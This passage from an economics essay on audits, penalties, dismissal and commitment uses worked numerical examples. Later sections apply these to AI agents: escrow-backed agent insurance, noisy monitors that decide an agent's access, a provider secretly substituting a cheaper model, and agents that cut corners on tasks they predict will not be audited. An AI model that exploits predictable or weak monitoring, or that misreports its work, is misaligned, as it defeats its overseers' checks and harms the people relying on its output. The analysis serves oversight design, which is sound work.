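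Most penalties are far below the maximum. Polinsky and Shavell note that most parking fines in the United States were under $50, and they cite an estimate that monetary sanctions on corporations averaged 33 per cent of the harm done. They think authorities could double many fines and spend less on enforcement with no loss of deterrence. This is good advice when offenders can pay the higher fines, but it doesn't help a principal whose agent already risks losing everything it has.

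### When audits make mistakes

Let d be the detection rate, the chance that an audit of bad work exposes it, and let f be the false-alarm rate, the chance that an audit of good work finds fault with it. Cutting corners now brings the agent b − pd(b + L) on average. Honest work brings it −pfL, because it sometimes pays the penalty anyway. The lowest audit rate that makes honest work at least as good is

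p = b/[d(b + L) − fL].

Suppose that d is 0.6 and f is 0.05. With L at 90, the required rate is 10/(60 − 4.5), or about 18 per cent, instead of 10 per cent. Most of the increase comes from missed faults. The rate would be 16.7 per cent with no false alarms and 10.5 per cent with no missed faults. Polinsky and Shavell study offenders who keep their gain. The deterrent is then p(d − f)L, so the two errors weaken it equally.

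When the penalty L is 5, no audit rate is high enough to deter the agent from cutting corners. Even if the principal audited every task, cutting corners would bring the agent 10 − 0.6 × 15 = 1, while honest work would cost it 0.25. These audits can deter the agent only if L is at least 7.3. If L is smaller, the principal needs better audits rather than more frequent ones.

False alarms also lead the principal to penalise innocent agents. If the audits deter all corner-cutting, every fault they find is a false alarm. With L at 90, the principal wrongly penalises the agent on about 9 tasks in 1,000. She throws away a good output each time, and her payoff is about 8.8 per task. The agent loses about 0.81 per task on average, and it will want more pay if it can refuse the job.

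For an agent that cares only about averages, this is no reason to avoid large penalties. Raising L from 90 to 990 cuts the required audit rate from 18 per cent to 1.8 per cent, and the honest agent's average loss rises only from 0.81 to 0.90 per task. But the agent now loses 990 about once in 1,100 tasks instead of 90 about once in 110. An agent that dislikes risk will demand extra pay to accept that. The heavier penalty saves the principal about 1 per task, so she should not impose it if the agent asks for more than that.

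Polinsky and Shavell reach the same conclusion for public enforcement. They point out that people who obey the law often far outnumber those who break it, so sparing them the risk of a wrongful fine can justify a substantial cut in fines. Raising the fine can be a mistake even without false alarms, when only offenders bear the risk. *law, public enforcement of* (2008), in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, explains that offenders who dislike risk fear a large fine so much that the authority can cut the detection rate more than in proportion, and it then collects less in fines. The lost revenue reflects the distress that the extra risk causes, and it can exceed the savings on enforcement.

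If nobody offends and audits are always right, nobody pays the fine, so risk aversion is no reason to keep it small. The strength of the argument from risk aversion therefore depends heavily on how accurate the audits are and how many people offend anyway.

Large penalties may also make audits less accurate. Polinsky and Shavell refer to work suggesting that large penalties make juries less willing to convict and offenders more careful to avoid detection. Suppose the principal raised L from 90 to 990 and the agent hid its shortcuts so well that the detection rate fell from 60 per cent to about 10 per cent. She would again have to audit 18 per cent of tasks, and anyone she wrongly accused would face a much harsher penalty.

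More accurate audits are worth a higher price. With L at 90, the error-prone audits cost her about 1.17 per task, including the good outputs she rejects by mistake. With perfect audits, she would need to check only 10 per cent of tasks, so she could pay up to 11.7 per audit, almost twice the price of an error-prone one. Perfect audits would also spare honest agents from wasting effort to protect themselves against mistakes. Polinsky and Shavell note that people often take excessive precautions when an inspector might misjudge how careful they were.

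### When the only penalty is losing the prize

A foundation can usually punish a dishonest grant applicant only by refusing the money. L is then zero, so the foundation has to check every winning claim, unless the applicant would have received something by being honest that it could lose by lying. Brzustowski and Erlanson's regulator creates such a loss with the basic allowance of carbon permits, which a firm forfeits if an audit shows that it exaggerated its request.

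When there is a single prize and the losers get nothing, the principal can save money only by deciding when not to check. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) show in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* that she should choose a favoured agent and a threshold in advance. If every other agent reports a value below the threshold, she gives the favoured agent the prize and checks nobody. Otherwise, she checks the agent who reports the highest value and gives that agent the prize only if the check confirms the report.

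Suppose that two applicants want a grant. Funding each one is worth between 0 and 100 to the foundation, with every value equally likely, and a check costs 8. The best threshold is then 40. If the other applicant reports exactly 40, funding the better of the two is worth 58 on average, or 50 after the check, which is the same as giving the grant to the favourite unchecked. Neither applicant gains by exaggerating, because nobody can win by exaggerating without being checked. The foundation averages 60.8 with this scheme, 58.7 if it always checks the higher claim, and 50 if it never checks. It still checks 60 per cent of the time, and it gives up some good projects by favouring one applicant.

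Sometimes the principal discovers the truth for free, but only after awarding the prize. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) studies this case. In one example, an employer hires one of several applicants, learns how good he is, and can then fire him or deny him promotion. By then the new hire has already had some benefit from the job, so even certain detection does not remove the whole gain from lying.

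Suppose that firing takes away 70 per cent of the job's value. A weak applicant who claims to be strong keeps the other 30 per cent if he gets the job. He will admit to being weak only if that gives him at least 30 per cent of a strong applicant's chance of being hired. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk find that, with many applicants, the employer should shortlist everyone above some threshold and a fraction of those below it, and then choose at random from the shortlist. With 20 strong applicants and 80 weak ones, she would shortlist all 20 and 30 per cent of the 80, or 24. She would then hire a strong applicant only 45 per cent of the time. With few applicants, the highest claim wins, but she limits how high and how low the claims can go.

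*Optimal assignment mechanisms with imperfect verification* (2023) considers how to assign prizes of different quality when the principal can't use payments and sees only noisy signals of each agent's value. These signals can still be useful if asking for the better prize carries a bigger risk of getting nothing. For example, a student who doubts his ability has reason to choose a normal exam over a harder one with a bonus for passing.

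### Leniency for admitting a fault

An agent often knows when its work is bad. Rewarding it for saying so encourages bad work, as the payment of 3 for admitting to a shortcut did. Kaplow and Shavell instead penalize the agent for admitting a fault, but by no more than the penalty it would face on average if it hid the fault.

Suppose the principal audits 10 per cent of tasks, the penalty is 90, and audits are accurate. An agent who hides a fault then loses 9 on average. If the principal charges slightly less than 9 for admitting a fault, a guilty agent will admit it. The expected charge for cutting corners is almost the same as before, so the agent does it no more often. The principal now needs to audit only the tasks on which the agent admits nothing.

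Leniency saves the principal nothing if the audits already deter everyone. But suppose that on 50 tasks in 1,000 the agent gains more than 9 by cutting corners and keeps that gain even if the principal rejects the output. Without leniency, the principal does 100 audits, which expose 5 of the 50 bad outputs on average. Leniency reduces the number of audits to 95 and saves her 30.

That saving is small, but she also learns about the other 45 bad outputs in time to reject them, which avoids a loss of 2,250. Kaplow and Shavell's model leaves out this benefit because the harm in their model has already happened. When a principal can still reject or repair the work, this benefit is a much better reason to be lenient than the saving.

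Audit errors make leniency more valuable in the model. The principal has to audit more often when audits are unreliable, so she saves more for each task she doesn't have to audit. Guilty agents who confess also face a known penalty instead of an uncertain one, which helps if they dislike risk. But innocent agents can still fail an audit by mistake, and if all the guilty agents confess, everyone who fails is innocent.

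Kaplow and Shavell extend the scheme to offences of different sizes. Suppose that admitting a serious fault costs an agent 9, admitting a minor one costs 3, and being caught lying costs 90 in total. The principal audits 10 per cent of agents that admit nothing, about 7 per cent of those that admit a minor fault, and none of those that admit a serious one. The 7 per cent comes from the same formula. An agent that admits a minor fault when it committed a serious one saves 6 if it isn't audited and loses another 81 if it is, and 6/(6 + 81) is about 7 per cent.

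Leniency works only if the principal can reduce the penalty. If an agent expects to be dismissed whether it confesses or is caught in an audit, it will stay silent and hope that nobody checks. To confess, the agent also has to know that its work is bad. Reports also take time to process, as Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge.

### Bonds and insurance

If the agent has too little to lose, the principal can ask it to post a bond, which is money it forfeits if an audit exposes bad work. A bond of 35 would raise the agent's possible loss from 5 to 40. The required audit rate would fall from 67 per cent to 20 per cent, and the principal's payoff would rise from 6 to 8.8, before any cost of the bond.

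The agent will want her to cover the cost of tying up money in a bond. If that cost is 1 per cent of the bond per task, her best choice is a bond of about 62, which brings L to about 67. She then audits 13 per cent of tasks and gets about 8.6 after paying for the bond. Even a fairly expensive bond is worthwhile here because the first few units of penalty save many audits.

A poor agent may not have the money to post a bond, and any agent has to worry that the principal will invent a fault to keep it. Insurance can guarantee that the victim gets paid. But an insurer that pays the penalty for the agent also reduces the agent's loss, which weakens deterrence unless the insurer raises premiums after a claim or monitors the agent.

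In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) propose a scheme for AI agents that they call insurance, although it works more like a bond. They point out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Under their scheme, the company that provides the agent makes specific promises, for example that an email assistant will write only to people on an approved list. The company also deposits money in an escrow account, which pays out under rules that the company can't change afterwards.

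Software records the agent's tool use, and digital fingerprints of these records make it possible to detect later tampering. A user who suspects a violation files a claim and puts up a small bond, which discourages frivolous claims. The provider then has three days to hand over the records. An independent verifier checks them against the promise, and if it finds a violation, the user receives a fixed payment from the escrow. The user also wins if the provider doesn't produce matching records in time.

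Hua and colleagues tested the checks on three sets of agent tasks. The checks detected a violation in 63.6 per cent of the runs that contained one and had a false alarm rate of 6.7 per cent. When the agents kept clearer records of permissions and actions, the detection rate rose to 79.8 per cent and the false alarm rate to 7.4 per cent.

If these figures held for a provider that gained 10 from each violation and lost 90 when the verifier found one, the verifier would have to check about 17 per cent of runs to deter violations using ordinary records, or 14 per cent using clearer ones. Those rates are not high, and false alarms would be more of a problem. If 5 per cent of runs contained violations and the verifier used ordinary records to check runs at random, about two thirds of the payments would go to users whose agents had broken no promise. That share should be lower if the verifier checked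 only claims from users who had noticed something wrong.

The scheme covers only promises that a program can check from the records, so it would catch a payment to a forbidden account but not a careless analysis. Users can also trick an agent into breaking a promise and then collect the money. Hua and colleagues accept this because they think an agent should follow its policies whatever the user does. The escrow money belongs to the provider, so the AI model itself loses nothing when it breaks a promise. The scheme can deter violations only by giving the provider a reason to test its agent better and restrict what the agent can do.

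## Dismissal as the penalty for a false report

An agent that can lose only 5 in pay has to face audits on two thirds of its tasks before it stops cutting corners. Larger fines and bonds don't help if it has no money. But dismissal also takes away the agent's future income, which it can lose even if it has no savings.

The agent's continuation value is how much more it expects to get if the relationship continues than it could get elsewhere. Suppose this is 85. If the agent loses its job as well as its pay when it fails an audit, its loss L rises from 5 to 90, and the audit rate needed to deter it falls from 67 per cent to 10 per cent.

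### How audits and dismissal combine

Let w be the pay the agent forfeits and V its continuation value, so that L = w + V. If b is again its gain from cutting corners, the lowest audit rate that deters it is

p = b/(b + w + V),

which is 10/(15 + V) in the running example.

Audits and dismissal are complements in producing deterrence, because each makes the other more effective. When V is zero, auditing one more task in a hundred adds 0.15 to the expected cost of cutting corners, which is p(b + w + V). When V is 85, it adds 1. Likewise, raising V by 10 adds 1 to the expected cost if the principal audits a tenth of the tasks, and nothing if she never audits. An agent that has no pay to lose and keeps its gain when caught is not deterred at all by audits without dismissal, or by dismissal without audits. (In the running example, audits can deter the agent without dismissal, but only because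 they cancel its gain and cost it 5.)

If the principal needs only enough deterrence to stop the corner-cutting, auditing and V are substitutes, so a larger V lets her audit less.

The principal usually has to pay to give the agent a continuation value, because the job has to be better than the agent's alternatives. Suppose that after each task there is a 1 per cent chance that the relationship ends for an unrelated reason. The agent then expects 99 more tasks on average, so a premium of r per task gives it a continuation value of 99r.

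| Continuation value | Premium per task | Audit rate needed | Principal's payoff after the premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 67% | 6.0 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 40% | 7.5 |
| 35 | 0.35 | 20% | 8.4 |
| 62 | 0.63 | 13% | 8.6 |
| 85 | 0.86 | 10% | 8.5 |
| 185 | 1.87 | 5% | 7.8 |

The best continuation value is about 62, which is also the size of the best bond when tying up money costs 1 per cent per task. The premium deters false reports as the bond does, at almost the same cost, and the agent needs no money up front. If the job is already worth 85 more to the agent than the alternatives, the principal can use the 10 per cent audit rate without paying a premium.

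False alarms make this penalty more expensive. With L at 90 and the error-prone audits from before, an honest agent fails an audit on about 9 tasks in 1,000. That nearly doubles the chance that the job ends after any given task, so the agent expects about half as much future work. To keep V at 85, the principal has to raise the premium from 0.86 to about 1.7.

### Cutting off a borrower without any audits

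*A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting* (Bolton and Scharfstein, 1990) shows that investors can reduce incentive problems by committing to stop funding a firm that performs poorly. Investors in the model never verify the firm's reports. As Bolton (2014) describes it in *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control*, the firm's earnings are private information, and access to new loans is the "carrot" that gets the firm to report high earnings truthfully.

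For example, the borrower who earns 20 or 80 with equal probability has a project that costs 30. If audits are impossible and there is only one loan, he always reports 20, so nobody will lend to him. Now suppose he has a second, identical project and spends whatever he keeps from the first, so he needs another loan to start the second. The lender offers that loan only if the borrower reports 80.

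On the second loan he will report 20 whatever he earns, because there is no third loan to lose. He therefore keeps 50 − 20 = 30 on average, and a borrower who earned 80 the first time will pay up to 20 + 30 = 50 to get the second loan. The lender collects an average of

0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (50 − 30 + 20) = 30,

which just covers the first loan. The threat of ending the relationship has made a loan possible that nobody would otherwise have offered.

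But half the borrowers really earn 20. They report it honestly and lose the second loan, although the second project would on average earn 20 more than it costs. Under the cut-off, a borrower gains an average of 30 over the two projects, compared with 40 if the lender could see his earnings for free. Chan, Fung and Lu (2014), in *Predation Due to Bargaining Power Difference in Financial Contracting*, restate the general version of this contract and point out that the two sides can't renegotiate to avoid the waste. After the first project, they are in the same position as if there had only ever been one loan, in which case nobody would lend.

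The cut-off also deters lying only if the borrower needs the lender's money. In this example, a borrower who lies hides 60, enough to pay for the second project twice. If he saved that money, he could lie and then fund the second project himself.

Rivals can exploit the cut-off too. If investors stop funding a firm after a bad year, a competitor has a reason to cause one, for example by starting a price war. Bolton and Scharfstein call this predation, and their paper is mainly about it. Investors can discourage it by making the second loan depend less on the first report, but that weakens the borrower's reason to tell the truth. If the lender in the example gave a second loan to one in ten borrowers who reported 20, the most she could charge a borrower who earned 80 would fall from 50 to 47, and she would no longer cover her costs.

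The lender may not need to cut off every borrower who pays too little. Goldstein's lecture slides, *Financial Contracting*, present a related model by Bolton and Scharfstein (1996). In it, the lender can shut down a project when the borrower fails to pay, and her best choice is the lowest chance of a shutdown that still deters him from hiding money.

Suppose the project costs 30 and first earns either 80 or nothing, with equal probability. If it keeps running, it later earns another 100, which the lender can't claim. A borrower who has earned 80 will pay up to 100β to avoid a shutdown that has probability β, assuming he can't default and then bargain for a better deal. If a closed project is worth nothing, the lender breaks even when 0.5 × 100β = 30, so she has to shut down 60 per cent of the projects whose borrowers pay nothing, even though all of those borrowers were honest and unlucky.

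If she could sell a closed project for 40, β would fall to 43 per cent. If the later earnings were 50 and a closed project were worth nothing, β would have to be 120 per cent, so no lender would fund the project. Goldstein notes more generally that large projects with a low continuation value are less likely to get funding, and that lenders are more likely to liquidate those that do.

In a longer relationship, the lender can also spread the punishment over many reports. In a model by Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, the entrepreneur's continuation value rises after she reports high cash flow and falls after she reports low cash flow. The investors pay her in cash when this value is above one threshold, and shrink or end the project with some probability when it is below another. A single bad result may then take away only part of her continuation value, but a long enough run of bad luck can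 still end an honest entrepreneur's project.

### Using audits to spare the unlucky

An audit can distinguish a borrower who had bad luck from one who is lying, so the lender can keep the first and dismiss the second. Suppose the lender of 30 can again audit a report for 5. She gives a second loan to everyone except a borrower whom an audit shows to have lied. On the second loan she uses the random audits described earlier, which leave the borrower 19.1 on average.

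If she audits a low report on the first loan with probability p, she breaks even by charging H = 40 + 5p for a high one. A borrower who earned 80 stays honest as long as

80 − H + 19.1 ≥ (1 − p)(60 + 19.1),

because a liar who gets caught loses his money and the second loan. The lowest p that satisfies this is about 27 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for a single loan.

| Policy over two loans | Low first reports audited | Honest borrowers cut off | Borrower's average gain |
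|---|---|---|---|
| No audits, no second loan after a low report | 0% | 50% | 30.0 |
| Random audits, everyone gets a second loan | 36% | 0% | 38.2 |
| Random audits, proven liars get no second loan | 27% | 0% | 38.4 |
| Free information | – | 0% | 40.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from no longer cutting off honest borrowers. Adding dismissal to the audits saves only another 0.2, because a liar already stands to lose a lot of money. Dismissal would save more with a borrower who had less to lose. Random audits would be better than the cut-off even without the threat of dismissal, as long as each audit cost less than 20. They would also remove the reason for predation in this example, because a firm whose earnings really were low would keep its funding.

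*Optimal Dynamic Contracts with Moral Hazard and Costly Monitoring* (Piskorski and Westerfield, 2016) reaches a similar conclusion about the savings from audits in longer relationships. In its model, a principal can motivate an agent through performance pay, monitoring, or both. Performance pay exposes the agent to luck, and a run of bad results can force the principal to end the relationship. Monitoring lets her weaken the link between pay and performance, which makes a costly termination less likely, so it partly replaces the threat of termination. Termination still occurs under the best contract, but only if it costs relatively little.

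Piskorski and Westerfield also find that monitoring and performance pay can each rise with past performance over one range and fall over another. A simple rule such as "audit the agents with the worst records most" may therefore not be best.

In *Dynamic contracting under soft information*, Roger (2019) models a chief executive with no wealth who runs a project and continuously reports its results, which only she can see, to the owner. The owner can pay for an audit that shows with certainty whether a report is true. If the audit exposes a lie, the owner dismisses her without pay. This is the harshest penalty possible for someone with no wealth, and she loses exactly her continuation value. She is tempted to exaggerate, so to keep her honest the owner must raise the probability of an audit at an increasing rate as the reported results rise.

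If the agent's continuation value fell to zero, she might as well lie, because she would lose nothing if caught. The owner therefore has to end the relationship while that value is still positive, and pay her that amount as she leaves. Roger compares this payment to a golden parachute, like the severance pay that Inderst and Müller's board offers to a poorly matched executive. The project may still be worth running at that point, in which case ending it is wasteful.

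Audits let the owner wait longer before terminating the agent. In the running example, a principal who audits 20 per cent of tasks must replace the agent once its possible loss falls below 40. If she audits half the tasks, she can keep it until its possible loss falls below 10. In Roger's model, the owner chooses how much to audit by weighing the cost of auditing against the benefit of a later termination.

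An audit wouldn't deter false reports without the threat of dismissal, so the owner needs that threat. But if she audits more, she has to actually dismiss the agent less often, including after bad luck.

### When monitoring supplies the threat

A principal who cannot adjust the agent's pay relies even more on dismissal. Wong (2022), in *Dynamic Monitoring Design*, gives the example of a medical board that wants a physician to provide good care. The board chooses how to monitor the physician and when to end the relationship, but there are no payments between them. If the board never tolerates shirking, its best policy is to look for bad news, which arrives at random times and leads to termination. As long as no bad news arrives, the monitoring becomes less frequent and more informative. Monitoring strengthens the threat of dismissal in this model because the board has no reason to dismiss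 the physician without bad news.

If the board can tolerate some shirking, the best policy begins with a trial period. Wong explains that bad news during the trial leads to termination and good news leads to tenure. The prospect of tenure gives the physician a reason to do good work at the start, but granting it means the board gives up its power to punish.

The principal may not need to dismiss the agent if an inspection affects the agent's reputation. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) study firms that benefit from a reputation for quality and a regulator that can learn their true quality only through costly inspections. A bad result damages the firm's reputation, and that damage serves as the penalty. The regulator also values the information for its own sake. According to Roger's summary of related work by Varas and Skrzypacz, the best policy is to inspect firms at random, except for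 those inspected recently.

Such an exemption would be dangerous in the running example, because an agent that knew it would not be audited for the next ten tasks would cut corners on every tempting one. An exemption makes more sense when quality changes slowly and poor work now will still show at the next inspection. A principal should therefore be careful about applying results on reputation to separate tasks whose faults she can no longer see once she has accepted the output.

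### Noisy audits and an AI agent's access

For an AI agent, the equivalent of dismissal may be losing its tools or its permission to act. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, separates an agent's capability, what it can do, from its authorization, what the principal lets it do. In this framework, monitoring affects which permissions the agent gets later, and the prospect of those permissions can influence how it behaves now. This is a reason to increase an agent's autonomy in stages, although the best path may sometimes involve reducing it.

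*Blackwell Boundaries* (Liu, 2026) gives a small numerical example of how noisy audits might support such a scheme. An AI agent can work honestly or deviate in one of two ways. After each task, the principal sees one of two signals, which could come from logs, tests or another model's judgment. She reviews the agent after a block of n tasks and restricts its access if a particular signal has appeared even once. The agent gains g from a deviation and loses L if its access is restricted, and it values a payoff one task later at δ times the same payoff now.

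In Liu's text, the second signal is the trigger, but the probabilities in the formulas fit a rule that uses the first. If the rule uses the first signal, the probabilities are as follows.

| Agent's behaviour | Chance of the first signal on one task | Chance of losing access after five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50% | 97% |
| First deviation | 40% | 92% |
| Second deviation | 73% | 99.9% |

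Liu concludes that the rule deters the first deviation as long as

g ≤ δⁿ[1 − (3/5)ⁿ]L.

With L at 90, one task per block and no discounting, this would cover any gain up to 36. But the condition leaves out what happens to an honest agent, which also loses access half the time. Only the difference between the two risks can deter it, so the correct condition is

g ≤ δⁿ[(1/2)ⁿ − (3/5)ⁿ]L.

The right-hand side is negative. The first deviation makes the agent less likely to lose access, so this rule encourages it. For the second deviation, (4/15)ⁿ replaces (3/5)ⁿ, and with one task per block, the rule deters it for gains up to 21. Longer blocks make the rule worse, because an honest agent becomes almost certain to produce the wrong signal at least once.

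Using the second signal as the trigger doesn't solve the problem, because it raises the risk of losing access by 10 percentage points for the first deviation but lowers it by 23 points for the second. The two deviations move the signals in opposite directions, so any rule based on a single signal will miss one of them.

The principal can do better by counting signals. Suppose she reviews tasks in blocks of 100 and lets the agent keep its access only if the second signal appears between 38 and 57 times in a block. An honest agent loses access about 7 per cent of the time. An agent that makes the first deviation throughout the block loses access about 70 per cent of the time, and an agent that makes the second deviation throughout loses it about 99 per cent of the time.

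She has to wait for this evidence, however. If the agent discounts a penalty by 1 per cent for each task of delay, a loss of 90 after 100 tasks is equivalent to a loss of only about 33 at the start. The review then deters the first deviation only if the agent's total gain over the block is below about 20. A large continuation value is much less useful when the audits are weak.

Liu's paper, which mainly compares monitoring systems, shows that a monitor that is better at recognising each kind of misconduct separately is not always better for deciding whom to dismiss. Liu describes another system in which each deviation is easier to distinguish from honest behaviour. An honest agent still produces each signal half the time, but one deviation produces the first signal 20 per cent of the time and the other produces it 80 per cent of the time. Yet a principal who sees only one signal, and thinks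 all three kinds of behaviour equally likely, may make worse decisions about access with this system. The two deviations average out to the same signal frequencies as honest behaviour, so she cannot learn from either signal whether the agent was honest.

### When there is little future left to lose

Continuation value falls to zero as a relationship approaches a known end. Suppose the agent has exactly 100 tasks and earns a premium of 0.86 on each. With 99 tasks to come, its continuation value is 85 and the principal needs to audit 10 per cent of tasks. With 50 to come she needs to audit 17 per cent, and with 10 to come, 42 per cent. On the last task the agent can again lose only 5, so the rate returns to 67 per cent. A fixed audit rate of 10 per cent would stop deterring the agent long before the last task.

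Bolton and Scharfstein's borrower shows the same weakness. He pays only 20 on the second loan because there is nothing left to take away.

The principal can avoid this by paying later. Instead of adding 0.86 to the agent's pay on each of the last 99 tasks, she could promise it a single payment of 85 after the final audit. The agent would then have 90 at stake until the end, counting the 5 in pay, so a 10 per cent audit rate would be enough throughout. Roger's owner delays the executive's pay for a similar reason. An impatient agent would want more than 85 to wait, and any agent would have to trust the principal to pay.

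Even a long relationship gives the principal little protection if the agent doesn't value the future. With the earlier premium of 0.86 and no fixed end date, an agent that values each task 10 per cent less than the one before it has a continuation value of about 7 instead of 85, and the principal has to audit 45 per cent of tasks. The continuation value would be zero, however long the current job might have lasted, if the agent could find an equally good job the next day and its new employer would never learn why it left.

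Liu's formula takes L as given, but an AI agent may not care whether it keeps its access. In that case the threat of dismissal, like the escrow deposit, may work only on the company that provides the agent, because that company stands to lose a customer.

Restricting such an agent can still protect the principal directly, since an agent without access can't do further damage. Suppose it spoils one task in ten, and she audits a tenth of its work and dismisses it the first time an accurate audit finds a fault. She catches it after 100 tasks on average, when it has spoiled about 10. The benefit of dismissal then depends on the replacement. If it is another copy of the same model, she can expect another 10 bad outputs before she catches that one.

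## Whether the audit threat is credible and hidden from the agent

So far the principal has carried out the audits she announced. In the running example, with 90 at stake, auditing a tenth of the tasks stops all corner-cutting. She then finds nothing when she audits, and each audit costs her 6. On any given day she would do better to skip the audits, and an agent that realises this will not believe her announcement.

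Commitment is the principal's ability to bind herself to audits that she would later prefer to skip. Without it, she audits only if she expects an audit to save her more than it costs. Even if the agent cut corners at every chance, only one output in ten would be bad, and an audit would save her 5 on average. An audit costs 6, so she never audits. The agent knows this and cuts corners whenever it can, which leaves her with 4 per task instead of 9.4. A heavier penalty would not help, because she would never audit and so would never impose it.

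### The inspection game

Suppose an audit costs 3 instead of 6, and the agent cuts corners in a share s of the cases where it can. A share 0.1s of all outputs is bad, so an audit saves her 0.1s × 50 = 5s on average. If s is above 0.6, she wants to audit everything, and the agent would stop cutting corners. If s is below 0.6, she wants to audit nothing, and the agent would cut corners whenever it could. The only outcome that can last is s = 0.6, where an audit saves her on average exactly what it costs.

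The agent must also be indifferent, or it would take either all its chances or none. As before, this requires an audit rate of b/(b + L), where b is its gain of 10 and L is its loss if caught.

| Agent's loss if caught (L) | Chances taken without commitment | Audit rate | Principal's payoff without commitment | Principal's payoff with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
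| 90 | 60% | 10% | 6.4 | 9.7 |
| 990 | 60% | 1% | 6.4 | 9.97 |

Economists call this situation an inspection game. The penalty determines how often the principal audits, while the cost of an audit and the harm from bad work determine how often the agent cuts corners. A heavier penalty lets the principal audit less, but the agent does just as much bad work, so her payoff stays at 6.4. The case for rare audits and large penalties therefore depends on the principal committing to an audit rate.

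Cheaper audits help the principal much more without commitment than with it. If an audit cost 1, the agent would take only 20 per cent of its chances, and the principal's payoff without commitment would rise from 6.4 to 8.8. With commitment and L at 90, the same price cut would raise her payoff only from 9.7 to 9.9.

The credibility of the threat also depends on how accurate the audits are. The error-prone audits from earlier caught 60 per cent of bad outputs and wrongly rejected 5 per cent of good ones. If the agent took every chance, such an audit would save 3 on average by catching bad work and lose 0.45 by rejecting good work, a net gain of 2.55. This is less than the audit's price of 3, so she would never audit, and her payoff would fall back to 4.

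The result changes if the principal keeps the penalty as a fine. With L at 90, exposing a bad output is worth 140 to her instead of 50, so she is willing to audit even when only about 2 per cent of outputs are bad. The agent takes 21 per cent of its chances, and her payoff rises to about 8.7. But a fine, like a bond, also gives her a reason to invent faults, because she receives income from it that she would not get from dismissal.

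### Loans without a promise to audit

A lender profits from exposing a lie. In the example where the borrower earns 20 or 80 with equal probability, the lender audits 4 in 11 low reports at a cost of 5 each. If rich borrowers are always honest, every low report is true and she would rather not audit. But if they lie one time in 11, one low report in 12 is false. Exposing a liar brings her another 60, so audits cover their cost on average.

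When the lender cannot commit to audits, she has to raise a rich borrower's payment from about 41.8 to 42 to break even, and she audits about 37 per cent of low reports. The borrower averages 19.0, compared with about 19.1 when she can commit. The loss is very small here because the sum she recovers from a liar is 12 times the cost of an audit.

Refunds for honest borrowers are much harder to sustain. In the improved version of the loan with a face value of 40, the lender had to return the whole payment of 39.7 whenever an audit confirmed a report of 40. Each such audit would leave her 44.7 worse off, including its cost, so she would not carry it out without commitment.

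Ordinary debt avoids this problem if a borrower who defaults hands over nothing until the lender forces him into bankruptcy. If the debt has a face value of 40, a defaulting borrower has 20 on average, so the lender gains 15 by paying 5 to collect it. She wants to do this after every default, whether or not she promised to. Lack of commitment can therefore lead her back to non-random audits, even though they cost more than random ones when she could commit.

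### Giving the principal a reason to audit

A contract can also pay the principal for auditing. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) study a user who buys text from an AI provider that might secretly run a cheaper model. The user sees a free but crude signal of quality, such as the length of the answer, and then decides whether to pay for a better evaluation. The provider's pay can depend on both the signal and the evaluation but can't be negative.

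If the user can commit to audit probabilities, no best contract exists, because rarer audits with bigger prizes for passing are always a little cheaper, as in Border and Sobel's example. Saig and colleagues consider two ways to rule this out. One caps the provider's pay after an audit at what it would have received without one. The other assumes that the user can commit to payments but not to audit probabilities, so she will audit at random only if auditing and not auditing cost her the same.

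The running example shows how a contract can arrange this. Suppose an audit costs 3 and the agent's loss of 90 consists of 5 in pay and 85 in future work. The contract lets the principal deduct 3 from the agent's pay whenever she audits a good output, and raises the agent's ordinary pay by about 0.31 to compensate. The deduction covers the cost of the audit, so she is willing to audit even when she expects to find no faults. Because an audited agent has slightly less pay to lose, the principal has to audit 10.3 per cent of tasks instead of 10 per cent. Her payoff is about 9.7, almost the same as with commitment.

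This is the opposite of a refund, because an honest agent now hopes to avoid an audit. The arrangement also relies on the principal choosing the right audit rate when she has no reason to prefer it to a higher one. Saig and colleagues prove that in their model, random audits without commitment never cost the principal more than a fixed rule about which signals to inspect, and sometimes cost less. But whenever the best such contract includes paid inspections, she would do better if she could commit.

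Another remedy is to pay for the audits in advance. If the principal has already bought 100 audits for the next 1,000 tasks and can't get her money back, she saves nothing by skipping them. She has to resist the temptation only once, when she sets the budget.

Too large a budget ties up money the principal could use elsewhere. In *Efficient Committed Budget for Implementing Target Audit Probability for Many Inspectees*, Yim (2009) looks for the smallest budget that achieves a given audit probability when the principal uses warning signs, such as a suspicious report, to help choose whom to audit. Yim proposes a rule called bounded simple random sampling, which needs no more money than either of two rules adapted from the single-agent case. With enough agents, it is nearly as good as the best possible rule.

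A lender with many borrowers can set aside less money per borrower for audits. In the two-income example, a lender who audits 4 in 11 low reports from 1,000 independent borrowers expects to do about 182 audits. She would need to do 364 if every borrower reported a low income, but a budget for 200 audits is enough more than 99.9 per cent of the time. With one borrower, she has to set aside money for a whole audit, although she expects to do only 0.18 audits on average.

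A principal who wants to keep her agent honest in future also has a reason to keep auditing. In the original example, where an audit costs 6, skipping the audits saves her 0.6 per task until the agent notices. After that, she gets 4 per task instead of 9.4. Over 100 tasks, she gains by stopping only if the agent takes more than 90 tasks to notice, though she will still be tempted to stop near the end. This incentive works only if the agent can find out afterwards how often she audited.

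The principal may also want to audit a new agent to learn its error rate and decide whether to keep it. This gives her a reason to audit even if she hasn't committed to doing so, but the reason weakens as she becomes surer about the agent.

### What the agent must not know in advance

The agent should know how often the principal audits, but not which tasks she will audit. If it can predict the audits, it works properly on those tasks and cuts corners on the rest. The audit rate then has no effect on the unaudited tasks.

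Partial knowledge of which tasks will be audited is also harmful. Suppose that the principal audits 10 per cent of tasks, the agent stands to lose 90, and it can recognise half of the unaudited tasks as safe. These make up 45 per cent of all tasks. The agent takes every chance to cut corners on them, so 4.5 per cent of all outputs are bad. On the remaining tasks, it faces an audit about 18 per cent of the time, which is more than enough to deter it. With audits at 6 each, the principal's payoff is 6.7 instead of 9.4.

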